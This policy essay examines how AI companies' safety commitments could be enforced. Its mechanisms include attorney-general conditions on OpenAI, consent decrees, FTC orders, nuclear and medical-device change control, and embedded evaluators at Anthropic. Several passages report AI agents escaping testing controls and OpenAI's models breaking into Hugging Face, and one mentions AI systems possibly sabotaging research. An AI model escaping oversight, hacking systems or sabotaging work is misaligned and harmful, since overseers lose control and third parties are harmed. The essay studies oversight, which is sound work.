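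The lender has to insist on this covenant's terms only once, when it agrees to provide the money. An ordinary covenant also depends on the lender's willingness to enforce it years later, when a waiver may be worth a great deal of money. A commercial bank might insist on the terms to satisfy its own investors or regulators. A public lender, or a government buying computing services for its civilian agencies, could make them a standard condition of its contracts, although a later government could stop requiring them in new ones.

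## Settlements, consent decrees and attorney-general conditions

A public authority can make a company accept safety terms that no lender or customer would insist on. It needs leverage, usually an approval the company wants or a lawsuit the company fears. The authority grants the approval or drops the suit in return for specified promises, and keeps the right to go to court if the company breaks them. Unlike a bank, it has no loan to protect, and its officials cannot lawfully sell a waiver.

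An ordinary settlement works like a contract, so if the company breaks it, the authority has to sue, prove the breach and ask a judge for an order. A *consent decree* is a settlement that a judge has entered as a court order. The authority can take a breach straight back to that judge, who can punish the company for contempt, and the company needs the judge's permission to change the terms. Some agencies can also issue binding orders of their own by agreement with a company, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law.

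### How two states got terms from OpenAI

OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general to restructure in 2025, because attorneys general supervise charities and its nonprofit parent is a Delaware charity with headquarters and assets in California. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, objected, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

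Both sides were under pressure. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* says OpenAI executives had told reporters the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had promised Bonta not to make that threat. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI was a very large employer and investor. The attorneys general obtained twenty paragraphs of conditions but let OpenAI abolish the caps on its investors' profits, which might eventually have sent far more money to the nonprofit. Obsolete judges the governance terms modest but meaningful, and the loss of the caps enormous.

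Once a transaction closes, an authority can no longer enforce its conditions by threatening to withhold approval. The two states' terms for the restructuring therefore had to include their own means of enforcement.

### What needs consent and what needs only notice

The California Attorney General signed a memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a parallel Statement of No Objection. The charter term discussed earlier allows the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

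The committee's power therefore does not depend on the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI raised a danger threshold, the committee could still stop a model that fell below the new threshold, but the memorandum does not require it to.

California's own rights vary with the kind of change.

| Change | Who has to agree | What California is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
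| Ending the memorandum | The nonprofit and California | A veto |
| Changing the company's mission, its control or the nonprofit's special rights over it | The nonprofit | 21 days' notice |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | The nonprofit | 21 days' notice |
| Materially changing the safety committee's authority | The nonprofit | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Amending the contract that gives the committee its approval right | The nonprofit and the company | A copy |
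| Rewriting the safety framework | The company, and possibly the committee | Nothing |

The notice requirement has some value because the 21 days do not start until the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the change. The state can then ask the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the memorandum, to step in. To block the change, however, the state would have to persuade a judge that it broke the agreement or charity law.

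The terms on the committee are less clear. The nonprofit promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would be a breach. But the same paragraph provides for notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which suggests that the nonprofit is allowed to narrow that authority.

A larger gap is that the nonprofit controls the company through a special Class N share, which the nonprofit's own board can decide to give up. The nonprofit would then lose both its control and its right to approve changes. California would presumably get 21 days' notice, because giving up the share would change who controls the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explain that the nonprofit could dispose of all its ordinary shares, a 26 percent stake, and still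 control the company's board.

The safety framework is not on the list of changes that require notice, although it is the document most likely to change. The committee's unpublished contract may give the committee a say over the framework. In 2025 OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached its "critical" danger level, because the existing text set out no safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain reports that by September 2026 the company had classed a model called Astra as critical for its hacking ability without making the update. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing and announced new safeguards in August, but it did not have to warn California that it would miss its own deadline.

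### The first year

Some of the terms have worked. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that besides its two formal requests to delay a model, the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. The memorandum also gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards. That criticism is fair about the numbers, but a plain duty with a deadline put a safety specialist on the board, and outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had met it.

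Vaguer terms have had less effect. A majority of OpenAI's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whose outside interests disqualify them. As Obsolete noted when the deal was signed, several directors the board treats as independent run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could gain from OpenAI's commercial success.

The committee also seems to lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, which leaves the work to part-time directors. The memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, although *OpenAI Report Card* treats staffing as the nonprofit's duty. If the company and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The directors who oversee the committee could therefore get it staff by asking.

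It is unclear how much the committee's power affects releases. On 28 September OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI attributed the decision to concerns its researchers had raised. The decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

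The most serious test followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The memorandum requires OpenAI to make senior staff available to meet California's lawyers every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Bonta nevertheless opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware also served a subpoena.

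On 16 November Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

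The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both of which the state could use against any developer. A claim under the memorandum would probably have been harder to win, because directors' motives are hard to prove and the text allows the committee to intervene but does not require it to. California reserved all its other rights in the memorandum, so it did not give up its general powers in exchange for these weaker ones.

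California and the nonprofit are the only parties to the memorandum, so others can do no more than ask the state to act. In May 2026, according to an Economic Security Project announcement, a coalition of nonprofits asked Attorney General Bonta to assess whether OpenAI's governance and its compliance with the agreement were adequate. His office later confirmed to the coalition, in reply to a records request, that it was investigating OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy.

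### When breaking a public promise is deception

California's suit relies heavily on what OpenAI told the public. American consumer law has long treated some broken promises as deception, even when the company had no contract with the people it misled. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and most states have similar laws. Under a 1983 FTC policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that would affect their choices.

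The easiest cases concern present facts. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its agents had escaped. If the state can prove both, the statement was false when OpenAI made it. Other states are also using consumer protection law. Alabama issued a subpoena in August to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls violated the state's statute, MLex (2026) reports, and Florida had sued in June over harm to ChatGPT users.

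A promise about the future is harder to challenge as deceptive, because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind. A prosecutor would normally have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or continued to advertise it after dropping it.

The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program, shows what kind of policy change the agency may challenge. Gateway's privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it started renting the information to marketers. Some weeks later it rewrote the policy to permit this, and applied the new version to people who had given their information under the old one. The FTC charged that renting the data while the old promise stood was deceptive, and that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair. In the settlement,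 Gateway agreed not to apply such changes to data it had already collected unless customers actively consented, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. It could still offer new customers a weaker policy.

Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge looks much more like a new policy for new customers, because the company announced the change and had not openly broken the pledge first. Gateway's customers had also given the company their personal details in reliance on its promise, whereas most of the people a pause would protect have never dealt with Anthropic. A stronger claim would need customers who had relied on a promise, such as hospitals that bought access to a model because the developer promised to maintain certain safeguards for the length of their contracts.

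Deception law therefore makes it risky to weaken a commitment secretly and fairly safe to weaken it openly. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace firm promises with phrases like "we aim to" and "where appropriate".

### What happened under the Facebook and Twitter orders

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first act of deception, which is partly why Gateway paid so little. Once a company is under an FTC order, each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000, and a company with millions of users can commit many violations.

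In December 2009 Facebook weakened its privacy protections by changing its website so that information some users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. This led to the FTC's first order against the company, made final in 2012. The order forbade Facebook to misrepresent its privacy practices, made it get users' consent before overriding their settings, and required an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. In 2017 the assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

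After that story became public, the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue. Its shares rose on the day newspapers first reported the figure. The company also accepted a new order that requires its chief executive to certify compliance personally, and he could face penalties for a false certification.

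In 2011, after hackers had taken over accounts, Twitter settled charges that it had misled users about its security. From 2013 to 2019 it collected phone numbers or email addresses from more than 140 million users for security purposes, but also used them to target advertising. In 2022 it paid $150 million, roughly 3 percent of a year's revenue, and accepted a stricter order.

Neither of the original orders prevented a serious violation, and in both cases the penalty came years after the conduct began. A frontier AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Facebook's case also suggests that an assessor whom the company selects and pays may miss the conduct the order is meant to prevent.

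Twitter's order proved more useful after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Musk told staff to give outside writers broad access to Twitter's internal systems. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress in 2024 that security employees had limited the access because they feared violating the order. In 2023 the company asked a federal court to free it from the order, and the judge refused. The order thus bound a new owner who had never agreed to it and gave employees a legal reason to resist his instruction. A company policy would have done neither, since Musk could have rewritten it.

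### How an order loosens

The leading case on changing a consent decree is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A 1979 decree required Boston officials to build a new jail with one inmate to a cell. Ten years later the number of inmates had outgrown the plans, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The lower court refused, because an older rule allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong". The Supreme Court found that rule too strict and sent the case back.

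Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to change a decree must prove that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and its proposed change must fit the new circumstances. It can show, for example, that the decree has become much more onerous or that unforeseen obstacles have made it unworkable. But a party that expected the difficulty when it signed faces a heavy burden. *Rufo* concerned a public institution, and federal courts have not applied it uniformly to private companies. California judges would apply their own state's rules, which also let them change an injunction when "the ends of justice" call for it.

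This standard would suit a safety commitment well. A developer could ask the judge to replace a testing method that had become useless. It could hardly claim that competition was unforeseen, since developers have complained about competitors for years. The authority could strengthen its position by having the decree state that both sides expect rivals to advance and a pause to be expensive.

But *Rufo* protects a decree only if someone opposes the change. If the company and the authority both ask to loosen the terms, the judge may hear no argument for keeping them. In May 2025 the US Justice Department abandoned proposed decrees on policing in Minneapolis and Louisville that the previous administration had negotiated in its last weeks. No judge had approved either one. Minneapolis remained bound by a separate settlement with Minnesota's human rights department, which a state court had approved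 in 2023.

An agency can drop its own order even more easily, and a change of leadership can quickly lead it to do so. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the case, reasonably objecting that the FTC was punishing a tool with legitimate uses. By December 2025 he was chairman, a presidential plan had directed the FTC to review orders that burdened AI innovation, and the agency set the Rytr order aside. The order had lasted about a year, while FTC orders normally last twenty.

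California's memorandum has no expiry date, and OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it or not enforce it. Delaware's separate conditions partly guard against this. If each state had a one-in-three chance of dropping its terms after the next change of attorney general, and the two decisions were independent, the chance of both doing so would be one in nine. States can also win large concessions without federal help. In August 2026 a group of them obtained $12.1 billion and child safety reforms from Meta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026).

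### What California could ask for next

The November suit gives California new leverage over OpenAI. If the two sides settle, the state could have a judge enter the terms as a court order that binds the company as well as the nonprofit. The state could also close the gap in the memorandum by adding the safety framework to the list of protected documents. The company would then have to give California 21 days' notice and get the committee's written approval before weakening the framework. The company could still tighten the framework or correct its technical details without delay.

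California could not rely on fines to enforce such an order. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for intentionally violating an injunction is at most $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a judge counted one violation per day, a company that kept a forbidden model available for a year would pay about $2.2 million. The order would have to let the state ask the judge to stop a release, and executives would have to believe that the judge would hold them in contempt if they went ahead.

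The state's bargaining power would depend on how strong its case looked and would apply to only one developer. Anthropic started as a corporation rather than a charity, so no attorney general could withhold a comparable approval when the company dropped its pause pledge.

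## Outside approval of changes, as in nuclear power, aviation and medical devices

In nuclear power, aviation and medical devices, a company has to persuade a regulator to allow a serious change before making it, whereas a state that objects to a change at OpenAI has to persuade a judge to stop it. Regulators could not review every new valve or line of software, so these industries use *change control*, a procedure for sorting changes by their effect on safety. The company describes the change in writing and checks it against fixed criteria. If the change meets none of them, the company goes ahead without applying to the regulator and records why. Otherwise it applies and waits for an answer.

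### How a nuclear plant sorts its changes

An American nuclear plant has a license and a *safety analysis report*, a long document that describes the plant, the accidents its designers considered and how the plant would withstand them. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, lets the operator depart from that report on its own unless the license itself would have to change or the departure meets one of eight criteria. The operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change would:

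1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
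7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used to show the plant was safe

The eighth criterion applies when an operator changes its calculation but not the plant. The operator may alter its method without approval only if the results are more cautious or essentially the same. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose.

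For every change the operator makes without NRC approval, it must record why approval was not needed. It must also send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months. NRC inspectors can check whether the operator correctly decided which changes needed approval, using guidance such as the NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001).

The word "minimal" is fairly recent. Federal Register (1999), which announced the current rule, explains that operators previously needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which included even very small increases in risk. Under an industry guide that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the limit. If the limit is 25 units and the estimate is 15, the operator can raise the estimate to 16 without approval, but not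 to 17. The operator can make such changes repeatedly, however, and seven of the largest allowed would use up just over half of the original gap.

Section 50.54(q) sets a simpler test for emergency plans. An operator may revise its plan without NRC approval only if the plan still meets the NRC's standards and the operator has an analysis showing that the revision does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. A revision reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform one of the plan's functions, such as warning the public. The operator can make such a revision only if the NRC approves it. For quality-assurance programs, the test in section 50.54(a) is whether a change reduces the operator's commitments, which is very close to whether it weakens them.

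The NRC has long aimed to decide nearly all license amendments within a year. The possibility of waiting that long gives an operator a strong incentive to conclude that its change does not need an amendment.

Southern California Edison faced that choice when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011. It concluded that the new design needed no approval beyond some related license changes. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unusual wear in thousands of others. The company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed shortcomings in the company's written evaluation.

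It is unclear whether a full review would have caught the design flaw. But Mitsubishi, which built the generators, later reported that its team had considered design changes that might have reduced the problem. One drawback, it said, was that the changes could have made an NRC review harder to avoid. The sorting rule may therefore have discouraged a safer design.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

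The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes it easier to tighten safety measures than to loosen them. Under section 814.39 of its device regulations, the maker of a high-risk device such as a pacemaker needs approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. But the maker can strengthen a warning or add a quality test while the FDA is still reviewing the change. For many manufacturing changes, the maker gives notice and can go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA aims to review a significant design change within 180 days.

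Most of the system's work is reviewing changes. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 5,829 approvals of changes to pacemakers and similar heart devices between 1979 and 2012, compared with 77 original approvals.

Machine-learning software changes even faster. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. A company whose program looks for strokes in brain scans could retrain it on new scans and release the new version without applying again, provided the new version passed the tests in the plan. The company would still have to apply before using the program on children if the plan did not cover that.

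An AI developer could use the same arrangement for its testing methods. An outside body would approve the standard that any new test must meet, and the developer could then replace tests as often as it liked.

### The 737 MAX

Aviation rules class a change to an approved aircraft design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same *type certificate*, the government's approval of a design. The FAA reviewed the amendment for about five years, but Boeing got a dangerous change through the review by understating it.

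The 737 MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could set it off. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the extension to low speeds and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

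Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed as early as 2013 how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes of one meeting, presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and more training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA treated the change as important.

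The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but it had delegated much of the technical checking to Boeing's own employees and relied on the company's descriptions for the rest. A regulator with a veto can still approve an unsafe change if the company controls the information the regulator receives. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, but only after the second crash.

### What outsiders can do at AI developers

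No American AI developer needs a regulator's approval to change its safety framework. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Anthropic has done the most to involve outsiders, and most of its arrangements for doing so concern its *risk reports*, the regular assessments of how dangerous its models are.

Under Anthropic's current policy, an outside reviewer receives a nearly complete version of the report within a week of when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer, and it can call for a review itself. Otherwise a review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and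 the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is good enough, even if the reviewer disagrees.

If Anthropic's executives justify going ahead largely by arguing that the company's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, they also need both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report. This gives the Trust a veto in the kind of case that led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, although the executives choose which argument to rely on.

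Outside criticism has had some effect. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. The terms of such reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from.

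In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto its findings.

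METR released its most important findings so far on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The policy's test for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

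METR could make this criticism because it had read both versions, whereas the FAA's training officials had only Boeing's account of MCAS. But the public still has to take much of METR's analysis on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

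The table shows what each outsider can do when a company wants to change its safety rules.

| Outsider | See the change first? | Comment publicly? | Block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, at a nuclear plant | Yes, if the operator sorts it as serious | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports | No right to | Yes | No |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Probably, through its access | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
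| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy, so a reviewer of risk reports can at least comment on those changes after they are made.

OpenAI's evaluators have less access. The company signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

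Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, as METR itself acknowledges, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's November reviews, published after the essay, show that the group will publicly contradict Anthropic on an important point. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whose powers come from a statute.

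A law could change that, and Amodei has since proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Under a rule like Schiff's, a developer would gain less by weakening its own framework, because it would still have to satisfy the regulator before each release. Approval at release would come too late for dangers that arise in training or testing, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

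### The effectiveness test on a real revision

Anthropic's narrowing of its Level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025 is a good case to apply the emergency-plan test to. According to Anthropic's change log, the old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a very capable government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

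The relevant function is preventing theft. After the change, the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop some people who might steal a model. On its face, this made the standard less effective, so the change would have needed approval.

Anthropic argued that the excluded attackers mattered little. For biological weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought they were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing it. It also argued that few employees could carry out a theft. For automated research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the work from inside. These may be good reasons to think the lost protection mattered little, but a nuclear plant operator would present such reasons in its application to the NRC.

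Anthropic could also have replied that it would keep the same locks and monitoring whatever the standard required, so its actual ability to stop thieves would not fall. An approver might accept that if Anthropic promised to keep those controls. The quality-assurance test is the better model for a safety framework because it would rule out this reply. It applies to commitments, and Anthropic's commitment had clearly shrunk.

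Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4. If an outside approver had spent 30 days reviewing the change, starting on the date it was made, the company would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release by about three weeks. The public does not know whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

### A license, agreed measures and speed

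A nuclear operator obeys the rules on which changes need approval partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut its plant. In the 1990s an engineer, George Galatis, objected that the Millstone plant in Connecticut was moving its whole reactor core into a storage pool at refueling, although its safety documents were based on normally moving only about a third. After the case became national news in 1996, the NRC would not let any of the plant's three reactors run until the operator showed it could follow its safety documents. Two were out of service for more than two years, and the third never reopened. No American AI developer has a license that anyone could suspend, so an outside approver would need a contract or a court order to enforce a refusal.

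The nuclear criteria also depend on numbers that both sides accept. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing comparable exists for the danger of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure it and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. For example, the November assessment's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, so an approver could honestly judge it to be above or below a threshold of two.

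Even without agreed measures, an approver can tell when a company changes its own measure. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy compared the actual rate of AI progress with the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. Suppose the rate would have halved without that help but instead stayed level. The actual rate is then double the comparison rate, which on the most natural reading meets the main condition for crossing the threshold. Under the July version, level progress does not cross the threshold. Anthropic could argue that the July version only clarified the April one, which also required a trend that could lead to further acceleration. That argument would not matter much under the eighth nuclear criterion. The company would still have to seek approval because the new method can give a less cautious result than the old one.

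Slow review is a serious difficulty, but sorting changes by how much review they need reduces it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and a year-long review would have left all four revisions pending at once. The late April revision, which gave the Trust its powers over outside review, tightened the policy and could have taken effect immediately under the FDA's approach. The other three each changed a danger threshold. The July revision also replaced a duty to share complete risk reports with all regularly cleared staff with a duty to share them with at least 200 employees. If an approver took as long over each of these three as METR took over its November assessment, no more than two would have been pending at once.

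Anthropic could try the sorting stage without a new law. It could write a short evaluation of each proposed revision, stating whether the revision reduced a commitment or changed a method of measurement, and give this to METR's team 30 days before the revision took effect. The team could publish any disagreement with the sorting. It could not stop the revision, but Anthropic would find it harder to pass off a serious revision as a minor one.

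## Duties to give reasons for weakening a commitment

Under a *reasoned-explanation duty*, a company can weaken a commitment without anyone's approval, but it has to give reasons for the change that a reviewer can test. American federal agencies have worked under such a duty for decades. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judges check whether the agency examined the relevant facts and explained how they connect to its decision, but may not substitute a policy they prefer.

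The Act does not apply to companies. But the courts have worked out in some detail what an agency must explain when it reverses its position, and a reviewer could ask an AI developer to explain the same things.

### Five cases about changing course

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to start fitting new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts within a few years. A new administration rescinded the rule in 1981, before it took effect. Most carmakers had planned to install automatic belts that owners could detach, and the safety agency doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

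In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency changing its policy must show it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but those reasons need not be better than the reasons for the old one. The Commission had decided that even a single swear word on television could be indecent, after years of tolerating isolated ones. The Court rejected some lower courts' reading of *State Farm*, which required an agency to show that its new policy was at least as good as the old one. An agency must still explain more if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

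For decades the Labor Department had accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisors, the employees who sell repairs. In 2011 it reversed this position with almost no explanation, although dealers had relied on it in setting up their pay arrangements. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new rule.

In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a program that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The government's lawyers had concluded that the program was illegal, mainly because of the work permits and other benefits. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the department should have considered ending the benefits while keeping the protection from deportation. The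 department should also have weighed the fact that people had enrolled in college, started careers and had children while relying on the program. The Court refused to consider further reasons that a later secretary gave nine months after the department ended the program.

The most recent case is the most useful to a company that wants to avoid explaining why it weakened a commitment. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA had encouraged them to expect one standard of evidence and then applied a stricter one. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of this complaint. A court first asks whether the agency changed its policy, and only then whether it explained the change. The FDA's guidance was so noncommittal that the Court found it hard to identify "any specific commitments" about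 evidence, so the agency had not abandoned any.

The FDA had been more definite about the manufacturers' marketing plans. It called them "critical" but then did not read them, "for the sake of efficiency". It no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because the agency would have refused the applications anyway. The justices sent the question of whether the error was harmless back to a lower court.

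Together, the five cases give a reviewer five questions to ask about a reversal:

1. Did the agency admit that it was changing its position?
2. Did it give good reasons for the new policy?
3. If the new policy rests on different facts from the old one, did it explain why it now sees them differently?
4. Did it consider narrower changes that would have dealt with the problem?
5. Did it weigh the interests of people who had relied on the old policy?

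### How much difference a reviewer makes

Agencies often fail these tests. Bethany Davis Noll of New York University counted legal challenges to the first Trump administration's regulatory decisions, many of which reversed earlier rules. Agencies lost more than three-quarters of these challenges, whereas under earlier presidents they had typically lost about three in ten. Judges also ruled against agencies for skipping public consultation or misreading a statute, so the gap does not measure the effect of the duty to give reasons alone.

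An agency that loses in court can usually try again with a better explanation. But the old rule often stays in force in the meantime, and the officials who wanted the change may leave office before they can make it. After the *Regents* decision, the administration had seven months left in office and never ended the program. The government that lost *State Farm* adopted a new version of the airbag and seat belt requirement in 1984.

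Corporate governance codes show how the duty works when no judge reads the explanations. Under a rule known as *comply or explain*, companies listed in Britain have to follow a code of good practice, on matters such as independent directors, or explain why they depart from it. Only the stockholders decide whether an explanation is good enough. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that more of them complied over time, but those that did not often gave standard explanations without describing their own circumstances. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that more than 60 percent of the explanations it examined across Europe were insufficient.

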